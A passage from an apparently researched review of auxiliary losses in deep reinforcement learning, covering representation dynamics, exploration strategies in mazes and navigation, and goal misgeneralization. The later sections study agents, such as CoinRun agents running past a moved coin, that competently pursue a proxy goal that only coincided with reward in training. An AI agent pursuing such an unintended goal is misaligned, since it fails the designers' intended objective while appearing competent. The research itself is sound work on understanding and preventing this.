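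They also trained value heads on the frozen features to reproduce the optimal action values directly. The average error was roughly the same for sufficient and insufficient features, yet the insufficient ones produced worse policies. Their explanation is that small errors in a few states can change which action has the highest value. A low average value error is therefore poor evidence that an auxiliary loss has not affected the policy.

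Adding coloured circles to the background at new positions each step widened the gap between sufficient and insufficient objectives. Circles that moved smoothly gave similar results. But Rakelly and colleagues warn that a more complex moving background could keep a small encoder from representing the fruit, even under forward information, because the background would also be predictable and take up capacity.

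### Auxiliary tasks and the spectrum of the transitions

Sufficiency concerns what the features contain after perfect training. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (2021) studies how the features change during training and links these changes to the eigenvectors of the transition matrix P. An eigenvector of P assigns a value to each state so that the expected value at the next state is the current state's value multiplied by a constant, the eigenvalue λ.

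In many cases λ measures persistence. Suppose a property takes the values +1 and −1 and keeps its current value with probability p at each step. Its expected next value is 2p − 1 times its current value, so λ = 2p − 1. If an agent moving between two rooms stays in its current room with probability 0.9 at each step, the pattern "which room" has λ = 0.8. A light that is on or off at random at each step has λ = 0.

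The paper analyses agents with many extra value heads on the same features. Each head has its own weight vector w and predicts Φw. If there is no reward, its one-step error is γPΦw − Φw, and the gradient step on Φ is this error times wᵀ. When the heads are very numerous and their weights random, the products wwᵀ average out to the identity matrix, leaving

dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)Φ

The part of the features that lies along an eigenvector therefore shrinks in proportion to exp(−(1 − γλ)t). With γ = 0.99, this gives:

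| Pattern over states | λ | Share left at t = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same value everywhere | 1 | 95% |
| Which room the agent is in | 0.8 | 35% |
| Whether the random light is on | 0 | 0.7% |

All the features shrink, but those for the light shrink much faster than those for the room. The remaining features align with the most persistent patterns, even though no loss explicitly favors persistence. If the light later mattered for reward, the agent's features would contain almost no information about it. When there is reward during training, the features can instead converge to multiples of the current policy's value function, which the agent needs but may not help with later policies.

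Another auxiliary task has each head predict the return for a different, randomly generated reward function. The features then converge to (I − γP)⁻¹Z, where Z is a random matrix, so they don't vanish when real reward is absent. In this example, the features for the room would end up about 4.8 times as strong as those for the light, a much milder preference. In Atari experiments, this task generally helped an agent in games with sparse rewards, notably Montezuma's Revenge, though learning was unstable in Seaquest.

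The theory rests on strong assumptions. The policy is fixed, every state counts equally, and each state has its own adjustable features, with no network to make similar images produce similar features. There are infinitely many heads, and their weights never change. P must also have real eigenvalues of different sizes and a full set of eigenvectors. When the head weights were also trained in a small gridworld, one feature first resembled a smooth pattern, as predicted, but later converged to the pattern with the most negative eigenvalue, which tends to change sign from one step to the next. The prediction may therefore describe early training better than the final features.

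This analysis covers only heads that predict values, but Voelcker and colleagues extend a similar linear analysis to two of the losses above. If all eigenvalues of the transition matrix P are positive, self-prediction alone tends towards the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Next-observation prediction finds the top k singular vectors of P, which best approximate the whole matrix with k features. The two sets coincide when P is symmetric. In both cases, the features depend on the environment's dynamics and not on reward. P also depends on the policy, so when the agent's behaviour changes, so do the features these losses tend to learn.

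### What the reward gradient can restore

These results don't show what happens when reward also trains the encoder. If the encoder discards information about the fruit in catcher, the critic will make large errors, and the gradient of its loss can restore that information. Whether the auxiliary loss counteracts this depends on its type.

Voelcker and colleagues consider a reward that is a combination of at most k eigenvectors of P. Features that span those eigenvectors can represent the value function exactly. They are also a stationary point of the self-prediction loss, because the next features are then linear functions of the current ones and can be predicted exactly. The joint loss with self-prediction therefore has a stationary point with no value error. The next-observation prediction loss is stationary only at the top k singular vectors. If the relevant eigenvectors lie outside their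 span, every stationary point of the joint loss with next-observation prediction has a larger value error than necessary, which is an example of the compromise at a joint minimum described earlier. The theorem doesn't show that training with self-prediction will find the stationary point with no value error, and Voelcker and colleagues leave the stability of that point open.

They tested these ideas on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with 30 runs per condition. The base agent was DQN, which combines Q-learning with a neural network. When the auxiliary loss alone trained the encoder, next-observation prediction did significantly better than self-prediction, which failed to learn any relevant features in several cases. When the value loss also trained the encoder, self-prediction was the better auxiliary loss in three of the five games, and neither auxiliary loss made the agent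 worse than plain DQN.

This is good evidence that the reward gradient can make up for information that self-prediction discards. Joint training did not help in Seaquest, the game with the sparsest reward, where next-observation prediction did much better alone than with the value loss. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that features based only on observed transitions may support better policy learning when reward is so rare.

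Their theory also predicts that self-prediction should have a particular advantage when observations contain distractions, meaning processes that run alongside the game and don't affect reward. To test this, they added either channels of random noise or two copies of the game Freeway played with random actions. With random noise, self-prediction had a small advantage in some games. With the Freeway copies, no method had a clear advantage, and in several cases the agents learned nothing. A predictable distraction is harder to ignore than noise, as one would expect with losses that favour predictable features, but the agent without an auxiliary loss struggled too.

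The sufficiency premise is therefore doubtful where reward is rare, even when reward helps train the encoder. Small networks may benefit most from auxiliary losses, although they have the least room for extra features. *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain* found that predictive losses improved and stabilised learning particularly in architectures with limited resources.

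### Whether these losses raise returns

Around 2020, CURL and similar agents combined self-supervised losses with image augmentation, which makes small random changes such as crops and shifts. The large improvement in learning from images seemed to come from the losses, but augmentation alone might have caused it. Li and colleagues separated the two effects in 2022 by adding 19 different self-supervised losses or combinations to SAC and giving every version augmented images. In all of them, the critic's loss also trained the encoder. They tested on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control problems, with 100,000 steps and ten runs per task.

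Eleven of the 19 losses did no better than a baseline with the same kind of augmentation and no auxiliary loss. None of the 19 beat DrQ or RAD, two agents that rely on carefully chosen augmentation alone. Agents trained with two of the losses did worse than SAC without augmentation. One of those two losses trained the network to detect whether two frames were in the wrong order. An evolutionary search for the best mixture of losses found one that slightly beat RAD but not DrQ, even though the search had used the same six tasks.

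The ranking changed in other environments. On seven Atari games, with 20 runs each, augmentation hurt performance, and reconstruction was the only loss that significantly improved it. On a real robot arm that had to reach a target, plain augmentation beat both CURL and a mixture of losses found by the evolutionary search. The six-task result is good evidence against crediting CURL's gains to its contrastive loss, but the study as a whole doesn't support a general ranking of losses.

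*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) also found mixed effects from self-prediction. It trained the critic's encoder in an on-policy agent to predict the features of the next observation and action. The effect of this loss varied more between environments than that of any other component tested, and the paper recommends testing the loss separately on each new application.

A more recent test by Liu and colleagues, from August 2026, used 28 tasks from the same control suite. Their agent combines self-prediction, next-observation prediction and a short-term reward forecast, and the critic's loss also trains the encoder. After 500,000 steps, it averaged 626 points out of 1,000 over five runs per task, while DrQ-v2, a newer version of the augmentation-only agent, averaged 510. Predictive losses look more useful than they did in 2022, although the two agents also differ in other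 ways.

The versions with parts removed allow a closer comparison. The full agent places small linear layers, called adapters, between the shared features and the self-prediction loss, so the shared features don't have to satisfy that loss directly. In the table, each task's normalised score is its result as a multiple of DrQ-v2's improvement over random play. The last column averages only the middle half of the tasks.

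| Version | Mean score | Normalised mean | Normalised, middle half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full agent | 626 | 5.05 | 1.61 |
| No next-observation prediction | 615 | 4.29 | 1.63 |
| No self-prediction | 608 | 2.62 | 1.26 |
| Self-prediction without adapters | 597 | 3.73 | 1.39 |

Self-prediction applied directly to the shared features lowered the mean score from 608 to 597 but raised both normalised scores, probably because it helped on hard tasks and hurt on easier ones, where there are more points to lose. Liu and colleagues suggest that the direct loss constrains the shared features too much. The normalised mean exaggerates the benefit because it gives great weight to tasks that DrQ-v2 barely learned. On humanoid-walk, for example, DrQ-v2 scored 2 and the full agent scored 15, and neither could walk. With 2 million steps, the full agent reached 316 on that task and DrQ-v2 reached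 19, so the advantage on hard tasks does seem real.

The benefit was less consistent on Atari when agents had little experience. The full agent averaged 0.81 of the human score, below the 0.90 of MR.Q, which uses self-prediction without predicting images.

Liu and colleagues also froze the trained encoders and tested how well a linear predictor could recover the simulated robot's joint positions and other physical measurements from their features. Features from the version without next-observation prediction were generally better for recovering the current measurements, while those from the version without self-prediction were better for predicting the next ones. These differences remained even though the value loss had trained both encoders throughout.

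## Effects on exploration and on the strategy an agent settles into

A reinforcement-learning agent collects its own data, and its features affect what it collects, so agents with different encoders can learn from different data. This makes the convergence premise less plausible, because it assumes that training leads to the same policy despite the differences that Liu and colleagues found between encoders.

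### How features change the data

During training, the agent repeatedly collects a batch of experience with its current weights, and the losses then change those weights. An auxiliary loss has no gradient term that favours some data over others, but it can still change which data the agent collects. When its gradient shifts some action probabilities through the features, the next batch contains different situations, and the reward gradient strengthens whatever behaviour happened to work in them.

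An invented example shows how this can decide which strategy an agent learns. At the start of each episode, an agent either circles the maze along its walls or heads straight for the goal. It heads straight with probability p, which rises with a preference θ according to p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If the two strategies have average returns R_straight and R_circle, the slope of the expected return is

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(R_straight − R_circle)

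Circling only requires the agent to judge its distance from the wall, so it soon returns 0.5. Heading straight requires a sense of direction that the features don't yet provide, so it returns 0.3 at first, though practice would raise this to 0.9. When p, the probability of heading straight, is 0.5, the slope is −0.05, and the agent drifts towards circling. Once p has fallen to 0.05, the agent practises the straight route in only one episode in twenty. Even if R_straight then reached 0.9, the slope would be just 0.019, compared with 0.1 at p = 0.5.

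Now suppose an auxiliary loss makes the features encode direction early on, so that heading straight returns 0.6 from the start. The slope at p = 0.5 is then +0.025, and the agent drifts toward heading straight instead, even though the reward is unchanged.

If both strategies had the same return, the slope would be zero for every p. On average, reward would then not reverse a preference that came from the features, and two agents could get the same return with different habits. How close two strategies are to a tie depends partly on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, reaching the goal in 100 steps is worth less than half as much as reaching it in 20. With γ = 0.999, it is worth over 90 per cent as much, so an agent has much less reason to give up a slow but reliable route.

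### Five strategies in a simulated water maze

In the Morris water maze, a standard test of navigation in rodents, a mouse swims in a pool of opaque water until it finds a hidden platform. *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* used a two-dimensional version with a square arena 300 units wide and an invisible 20-unit platform near the south-east corner. The agent has 12 sight lines, which give the colour and distance of the wall ahead. At each step it can turn left, turn right, move forward 10 units or do nothing. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the platform and 0 otherwise. An episode ends after 200 steps if the agent hasn't found the platform.

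Most of the experiments used a version of the task whose only landmark is a small poster on the north wall. It is hard because the agent can't turn and move at the same time, so looking for the poster takes time. The agents trained with PPO for 3 million steps. Their networks had a memory layer followed by policy and value branches, with 16 units in every layer.

The researchers sorted the agents' paths into five strategies:

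- Direct: the agent goes to the platform with few detours.
- Indirect: it heads for the platform after a few detours.
- Corner test: it runs to a corner, usually the one it happens to face, and then corrects its course.
- Circling: it follows a fixed track around the arena that is likely to cross the platform eventually.
- Stuck: it barely moves from its starting point.

They count the first three as spatial strategies. To classify thousands of paths, they drew each one as an image and fine-tuned an image-recognition network on 100 to 200 hand-labelled examples of each strategy. On validation examples, the classifier was right about 80 per cent of the time, and over 90 per cent when separating only spatial from non-spatial strategies. For each training condition, 10 agents played 100 episodes at each of eight points in training, always from the same starting positions.

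The labels describe paths, and a single strategy can produce paths with different labels. In a version where all four walls looked alike, the only workable strategy was to try the corners in turn, but the classifier labelled about a quarter of the paths direct, a quarter corner tests and half circling, depending on how many corners the agent had to try. A change in the mix of labels is therefore better evidence about strategy than any single label.

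The study compares three kinds of auxiliary task:

| Kind | What the agent predicts or is paid for | Early learning | Final performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numerical | Distance to the platform, angle to a compass direction, or steps left in the episode | Mostly unchanged | Mostly unchanged |
| Categorical | Which way to turn to face a compass direction, which wall it faces, or which quarter of the arena it is in | Slower | Better |
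| Reward-based | A small bonus for being near the platform or for entering a new part of the arena | Faster with the bonus for new areas | No significant gain |

Unlike most of the numerical tasks, predicting the angle to east helped throughout training. The third kind consists of auxiliary rewards, so those agents had a reason to act to earn them. Most of the prediction targets came from the simulator, so they are supervised rather than self-supervised. The agent could obtain only the number of steps left from its own experience, and predicting it brought no significant improvement.

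Without an auxiliary task, agents still relied on circling near the end of training. With categorical tasks, circling mostly disappeared from the final policies, and many agents hardly used it at any stage. However, agents with each kind of auxiliary task did some circling midway through training and sometimes at the end. Early in training, more of the agents with categorical tasks were stuck. Circling is easy to discover because it needs no knowledge of direction, and an agent that never learns it takes longer to start succeeding regularly.

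The researchers propose a mechanism similar to the loop above. Units that respond to the agent's heading or position formed mostly within the first million steps, and the policy kept improving afterwards. These units formed more strongly in agents with categorical tasks. Agents whose units responded more clearly to heading also took direct routes more often. But they measured these responses along whatever paths each agent chose, so taking direct routes could partly explain the clearer responses. Feeding every agent the same recorded paths would show whether the responses still differ when the paths don't.

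### Gradient agreement did not predict the benefit

The researchers also tested whether the cosine between the auxiliary and reinforcement-learning gradients, which Du and colleagues use to filter auxiliary updates, could explain which tasks helped. They froze agents at eight points in training and computed auxiliary gradients on ordinary batches of 1,600 steps. They estimated the reinforcement-learning gradient on batches of 25,600 steps, which made it much less noisy.

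The average cosine was slightly positive for every prediction task except predicting the number of steps remaining, where it was negative. The positive values had no clear relation to the effect on performance. The categorical tasks had cosines near zero but still improved the final policies.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because the cosine similarity between gradients concerns only the next small update. It can't measure how useful a sense of direction will be later, or how the agent's data will change with its policy. If auxiliary losses change strategies through this feedback between policy and data, gradient agreement at a single moment should be a poor guide to their effect.

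### How far the water maze results carry

The researchers chose a batch size of 1,600 steps because it left room for improvement. Each of the 100 parallel copies of an agent contributes only 16 steps per batch, so many batches contain little reward. Agents trained on batches of 3,200 steps or more did well without any auxiliary task. With 64 units per layer and batches of 20,000 steps, agents learned what the researchers regard as highly optimal strategies, and the mix of strategies developed much as it had with the categorical tasks.

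Better training and a suitable auxiliary loss therefore each led to similar habits. The categorical tasks seem to have made up for noisy gradients and a small network, and they might have much less effect on an agent that already trains well. The researchers expect auxiliary tasks to matter more in complex environments, where large enough batches may be impractical. This is plausible but can't be established from results in one small maze.

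The strategy comparisons also rest on charts of 10 agents per condition, without significance tests on the strategies themselves. The experiment had no stop-gradient or shuffled-target control, so it doesn't isolate feature shaping as cleanly as the tests described earlier. Still, the drop in circling was large and appeared with several categorical targets.

### Exploring a maze and returning to the goal

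Some studies of larger agents also report how the agents behave. In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained A3C agents in first-person 3D mazes with two kinds of auxiliary loss. One had the agent predict a coarse 4-by-16 depth map from the colour image, with targets from the game's renderer. The other had it predict loop closure, meaning whether it had returned to a place it visited earlier in the episode, with targets from the agent's velocity.

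In the random-goal mazes, the goal moves between episodes but stays put within one. Each time the agent reaches it, the game sends the agent to a new starting point, so a good agent explores once and then remembers the way back. The table gives results over 100 test episodes for the best single agent of each type:

| Maze and agent | Episodes with the goal found | First find | Later finds | Score |
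| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, no memory | 88 | 11.0 s | 9.9 s | 64 |
| Small, memory | 85 | 11.1 s | 9.2 s | 66 |
| Small, depth prediction | 100 | 14.0 s | 7.1 s | 91 |
| Large, no memory | 93 | 27.3 s | 28.2 s | 77 |
| Large, memory | 74 | 21.5 s | 29.7 s | 51 |
| Large, depth prediction | 79 | 15.4 s | 15.0 s | 109 |

In the small maze, the agent with depth prediction took longer to find the goal the first time but returned to it much faster. In the large maze, it had the highest score even though it failed to find the goal in 21 of its 100 episodes, compared with 7 for the agent without memory. An average score would not show either of these differences.

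This agent's results can't be attributed to depth prediction alone, because the agent also had a second memory layer and received its own velocity, previous action and previous reward as inputs. Mirowski and colleagues also trained the comparison agents on clipped rewards, which made an apple (1 point) worth as much as the goal (10 points). The base A3C agent learned unstably without clipping, but depth prediction seemed to reduce this problem, so they could train this agent on the true rewards. An auxiliary loss can thus affect behaviour indirectly, by making it practical to train on a reward that better reflects what the designer wants.

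A comparison that used the same network and clipped rewards in both versions better isolates the effect of reward prediction. Adding reward prediction increased the area under the learning curve in four of five mazes, for example from 37.0 to 68.3 in the large random-goal maze. In the fifth, a small maze with four nearly identical arms, the area fell from 143.3 to 128.2. These figures measure only reward collected over training, so they don't show whether the agents took different routes.

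### Reaching a point and finding an object

Ye, Batra and colleagues (2020), in *Auxiliary Tasks Speed Up Learning PointGoal Navigation*, used self-supervised losses in scans of real houses. The agent has a camera and a position sensor and must reach given coordinates in a house it has never seen. The usual score, SPL, is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the agent's path, with 0 for a failure. Dividing average SPL by the success rate therefore gives the average efficiency of the successful trips, which is the last column here:

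| Auxiliary loss | Success | SPL | Efficiency when successful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.4% | 0.545 | 0.76 |
| Time between two observations | 75.6% | 0.564 | 0.75 |
| Inverse dynamics | 79.8% | 0.588 | 0.74 |
| Contrastive prediction, 16 steps ahead | 81.9% | 0.663 | 0.81 |

Agents trained with either of the first two losses reached the goal more often than the baseline but took slightly less efficient routes. Ye and colleagues also report that these agents "wander more". The contrastive loss improved both success and efficiency. The differences in efficiency are small, and each version had only four training runs. The less efficient agents may also have succeeded in harder houses where the baseline failed, which would lower their average efficiency even if their habits had not changed. Still, the results show that success and efficiency can move in different directions under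 an auxiliary loss.

As in the water maze, the auxiliary losses slowed learning at the start. Agents with a single auxiliary loss overtook the baseline after about 4 million frames, and those with several losses on the same memory layer took about 5 million. Ye and colleagues suggest that the losses distract an agent from its first rare successes.

The table shows results after 40 million frames. The baseline method can reach 99.9 per cent success without auxiliary losses if it trains for 2.5 billion frames. The gap in success must therefore nearly close with enough training, so at 40 million frames it mostly reflects learning speed. It is unknown whether the gap in efficiency would also close.

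Finding a type of object, such as a chair, is harder because the agent doesn't know where to go. In *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation*, Ye, Batra and colleagues (2021) gave agents six auxiliary losses and an extra reward for visiting new areas. When they removed three of the losses, one at a time, success fell from 34.4 per cent to between 32.4 and 34.1 per cent, within the margins of error. The exploration reward changed behaviour more visibly, with some agents seeing the target, approaching it and then walking past it to explore further.

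Agents that could tilt their cameras learned to walk through the houses while looking mostly at the floor, even though looking ahead gives a better chance of spotting a distant object. Ye and colleagues suggest that the simpler view makes it easier for the network to keep its memory stable. The predictive losses are another possible cause, since a plain floor is easy to predict, although they don't reward the agent for choosing easy views. The tests that removed auxiliary losses don't show whether the losses caused the habit, because they used agents that could only look straight ahead. Showing this would require training a camera-tilting agent without those losses.

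### Predicting a written description of the agent's state

*State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026) tests an auxiliary task with very sparse rewards. The method, STRAT, adds a head that predicts a short text describing the agent's position and heading, the goal, the current subgoal, the agent's last action and whether that brought it closer, and what it is carrying. The text follows a template of 90 tokens (words or numbers), 24 of which vary.

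The agent lives in a 9 by 9 grid but sees only a 5 by 5 window. It isn't told the goal or the rules by which objects turn into other objects, and it gets a single reward at the end of a successful episode. Nasir and colleagues trained PPO agents with and without the extra head on 60 tasks, 15 of each type below, with 10 random seeds per task.

| Type of task | What it requires | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
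| Placed | Reach or hold an object already on the grid | Both agents succeed |
| Go-hold | Make the object first by walking and picking things up | STRAT better on all 15 |
| Beside | Make an object and put one thing beside another | STRAT better on 40 per cent, both fail on the rest |
| Align | Line up two objects at some step along the way | Both fail |

On some of the middle tasks, plain PPO failed outright while the agent with STRAT learned to succeed. The two agents differed only in the auxiliary loss, so this is strong evidence that such a loss can determine whether an agent learns a useful policy. It is weaker evidence that a self-supervised loss can do so, because the simulator supplies the labels for the agent's exact position, the goal and the subgoals, none of which the agent can observe directly. The label for progress comes from the agent's own critic.

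Nasir and colleagues describe tests on two Go-hold tasks in which the agent predicted only part of the full description. Predicting only position and action worked well, but predicting only the goal and subgoals hardly helped, even though they amount to a plan for solving the task. On one of the tasks, the mean return from predicting only the goal and subgoals was around 0.1. Removing position from the full description made the agent worse.

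They explain this by analogy with human navigation, where knowing a landmark is little use to someone who doesn't know where they are. The data suggest a simpler explanation. Each task has one fixed goal, so the head can learn to output that goal without using the features. An agent that never completes the first subgoal also sees the same subgoal label throughout. These targets therefore yield little gradient for the encoder until the agent starts to succeed, whereas the agent's position changes from the first episode. If this is right, an auxiliary target helps with sparse rewards only if it varies in the data that an unsuccessful agent collects.

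### Bias or better optimisation

All these differences count as bias under the definition used here, because they separate an agent from its matched counterpart, but they could arise in two ways. The auxiliary loss might improve optimisation of the same reward by helping an agent reach a higher-reward policy that it would otherwise have missed. Or it might affect which of several equally rewarded policies the agent settles into, without improving optimisation.

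STRAT's gains are clearly of the first kind, since the agents without the extra head often earned almost no reward. The water maze results mostly are too. Direct routes reach the platform sooner, so discounting favours them over circling, and better-trained agents without auxiliary losses also came to prefer them. However, many agents with categorical tasks skipped the circling phase that even the large, well-trained agents went through during training.

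None of these experiments cleanly tests the second possibility, because none compares the routes of agents whose returns have levelled off at the same value. The closest evidence comes from the water maze, where several auxiliary tasks led to a steadier rise in spatial strategies without significantly improving performance. With 10 agents per group, though, the returns may still have differed.

People train agents with limited data and a fixed stopping point, so the convergence premise fails even when the cause is better optimisation. The same loop can also lead to a worse policy, as may have happened with image reconstruction on Labyrinth. A strategy that is better in training isn't necessarily better elsewhere. If someone moved the hidden platform to another corner, an agent that circles at the right distance from the walls would probably still find it, while one that learned to head south-east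 would go to the wrong place.

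## Effects on which goal an agent pursues in new situations

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that only coincided with the reward during training. For example, an agent that heads straight for the corner where the platform used to be still navigates well, but no longer earns reward for it. This is a case of bias in new situations, which the coverage premise rules out.

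*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses "intended objective" for the goal that the designer rewards and "behavioural objective" for the goal that the agent's actions appear to serve. An agent that bumps into walls when the maze changes has lost its skills, which is a capability failure, and has no clear behavioural objective there. To test whether an agent has a behavioural objective, the researchers compare two explanations of its path: an agent was heading for some goal, or a device was reacting in a fixed way to whatever lay in front of it. They tried this on paths they had constructed in a gridworld. They calculated that paths to the goal's old location were about eight million times more probable under the agent explanation. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the method gave only a 7 per cent probability that they came from an agent. The calculation is impractical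 in complex environments, so in the experiments on trained agents the researchers moved the goal and recorded where the agent went.

### The coin at the end of the level

The agents mentioned earlier, which generally ignored a moved coin and ran to the end of the level, were playing the game CoinRun. An agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, 10. The researchers changed the game so that the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

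During training, getting the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward. Agents that ran past a moved coin might have been heading for the end wall rather than just moving right, so the researchers tried a wall that agents could pass through. All 114 times an agent reached this wall, it went through and kept moving right.

An agent moving right will often hit the coin by accident, so its success rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. The agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of them, while a simple program that cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.5 per cent. The trained agent was also better at avoiding monsters and lava, which could explain the difference.

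Changing the training levels largely fixes the problem. When the coin was placed randomly in 2 per cent of training levels, agents became much more likely to pursue it, and more randomization helped further. A policy that ignored the coin would have lost at most 2 per cent of the available return, but that was enough for training to favour policies that pursued the coin.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a condition under which a policy with nearly optimal training return may still pursue the wrong goal. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still fall well short on the right one. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a fraction α of training levels are distinguishing, and training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible.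 If α is no larger than ε, that policy may pursue the wrong goal perfectly after deployment. In the original CoinRun experiment α is 0, so even a policy with the highest possible training return may ignore the coin.

The theorem doesn't determine which of the permitted policies training will find. That depends on inductive bias, which auxiliary losses are meant to change. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a remedy that changes which levels the agent trains on, not its features. An adversary keeps choosing levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, so an agent that ignores the true goal meets more and more levels where doing so lowers its reward.

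These experiments show that goal misgeneralization can happen, but not how common it is. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that introduced the term, acknowledges that many of its examples were designed to produce the failure. It proposes measuring how often a feature that is fixed in training causes the failure when it varies at test time.

### Why the easiest feature tends to win

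If several goals earn the same reward, a learner will probably adopt one that depends on features it can easily use. This follows from how gradient steps divide credit. Suppose a policy chooses between objects by giving each a value

v = s_c·w_c + s_s·w_s

where s_c and s_s measure how strongly the features signal that the object has the rewarded colour and the rewarded shape, and w_c and w_s are weights that start at zero. The object that gives reward always has both properties, so reward alone cannot separate them. The gradient for w_c is proportional to s_c, so w_c grows in proportion to s_c. The contribution of colour to the value, s_c·w_c, is therefore proportional to s_c². If the colour signal is twice as strong as the shape signal, colour ends up with four times as much of the credit.

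This is a simple case of a model from *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026). In the model, training stops when the value of the rewarded object reaches 1/τ, where τ is the strength of a bonus for varied behaviour. The table uses invented signal strengths and 1/τ = 4. At test, the agent chooses between an object with only the right colour and one with only the right shape.

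| Colour signal | Shape signal | Value of the rewarded object | Value with colour only | Value with shape only | Chooses by colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 92% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 18% |

All three agents value the rewarded object equally and would act alike in training, but two of them have opposite preferences at test. An auxiliary loss that strengthened the shape signal would move an agent toward the lower rows of the table without any change in the reward, if the policy head used the signal as it does in this model.

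Brown and Young fitted the full model to agents they had trained in small mazes to reach an object of a fixed colour and shape. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. Although nothing in training had required consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects, a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. Shape generally influenced the choice more than colour. In an earlier maze experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, colour mattered more than shape. Agents that had learned to find a yellow diagonal line chose a yellow gem over a red diagonal line 89 per cent of the time. Which feature is easiest depends on the objects and the network.

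Brown and Young also trained agents on one rewarded object and then on another. Preferences from the first stage persisted, and if the two objects shared a feature, agents learned to value the second object's new feature less. An auxiliary loss that makes a feature usable early might have a lasting effect too, even if the loss's weight later falls to zero. But Brown and Young varied rewards, not auxiliary losses, and trained only one agent per sequence. A version of their model that left out the order of the stages fitted nearly as well, so order seems to matter less than which objects the agent trained on.

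In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built classification datasets with two features that varied in how well they predicted the label and how easily a network could extract them (their "availability"). They conclude that over-reliance on available but less predictive features is a basic characteristic of deep non-linear networks. However, availability is an imperfect guide to which features a network will use. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that its measure of availability rises with a feature's correlation with the label, so the two factors are hard to separate. The measure also fails to detect a shortcut that a network learns later than another one. Both papers study supervised learning, where the network's outputs don't affect its training data.

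A goal can also be easy because the agent gets more practice at it. In another game in the CoinRun paper, agents collected keys to open chests and received reward only for opening chests. They trained with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When they later played with twice as many keys as chests, they still went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Some tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys they already had.

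### Predicting explanations changes which feature agents follow

*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence that an auxiliary loss can change an agent's behavioural objective. The agents had to find the odd one out among four objects. In the two-dimensional version, the agent moved around a square room and chose an object by walking onto it, which gave a reward of 1 for the right object and 0 for the others.

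Agents can strongly prefer easy features, as Lampinen and colleagues found in their ordinary tasks. In each episode, one object was unique in its position, colour, shape or texture, and the values of the other three properties came in pairs. Agents without explanations quickly learned the episodes in which position mattered and partly learned those in which colour mattered. They learned almost nothing about shape and texture, and finished with 62 per cent of their choices correct. Similar agents made some progress when trained only on episodes in which shape or texture mattered, so the easy features seem to have held back learning about the hard ones.

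In the experiment on goals, every training episode had four objects. Three had the same colour, shape and texture, and the fourth differed from them in all three attributes. An agent could earn full reward by looking for a unique colour, shape or texture, or any combination of these. The colours, shapes and textures changed from episode to episode, so the network could learn to tell a colour from a shape even though the object that was unique in one was always unique in the others.

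Besides the usual policy and value heads, the agent had a head on the shared encoder that had to predict a sentence. When the agent stood next to an object, the target sentence described the object. After the agent made a choice, the target sentence explained why the choice was right or wrong, for example "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". In this experiment, each agent's sentences concerned only one property, which was colour for some agents, shape for others and texture for the rest. The sentences were never inputs to the policy and had no effect on the reward.

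At test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. The fourth was not unique in any way. The table shows how often agents chose the object that was unique in each property:

| Property | Agents without explanations | Agents with explanations of that property |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

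The percentages for agents without explanations add up to 95, so these agents nearly always chose an object that was unique in some way. They had kept their skill but followed a different kind of uniqueness from the other agents. Each condition had only three training runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The direction of the effect is clear, however, because the difference for texture is 71 points and the standard deviation between runs was under 8 points in every case.

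The coverage premise is therefore false for auxiliary losses in general. The reward was compatible with all three goals, and an auxiliary loss that was not part of the reward and was not used to select actions largely determined which goal the agents pursued. This is a stronger result than faster learning or a higher return, because the designers could steer the agents towards any of the three goals.

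### Whether the result extends to self-supervised losses

The simulator generated the explanations from its knowledge of the task, and the designers chose which property they would mention, so the explanations are not self-supervised targets. A loss for predicting the next image involves no such choice. Lampinen and colleagues contrast explanations, which emphasize what matters for the task, with unsupervised objectives that are independent of it.

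Sentences such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped" may give the agent a cue about which property is rewarded, as well as better features. The target sentence pairs the word "correct" with one kind of uniqueness. Lampinen and colleagues say there were no direct cues linking the reward to the explained property rather than the others, but that is true only of the reward itself. The network started with no knowledge of language, so it could not use "because" as a person would. But to predict the sentence, its features had to represent the outcome of the choice together with uniqueness in texture, which is very close to what the policy needed.

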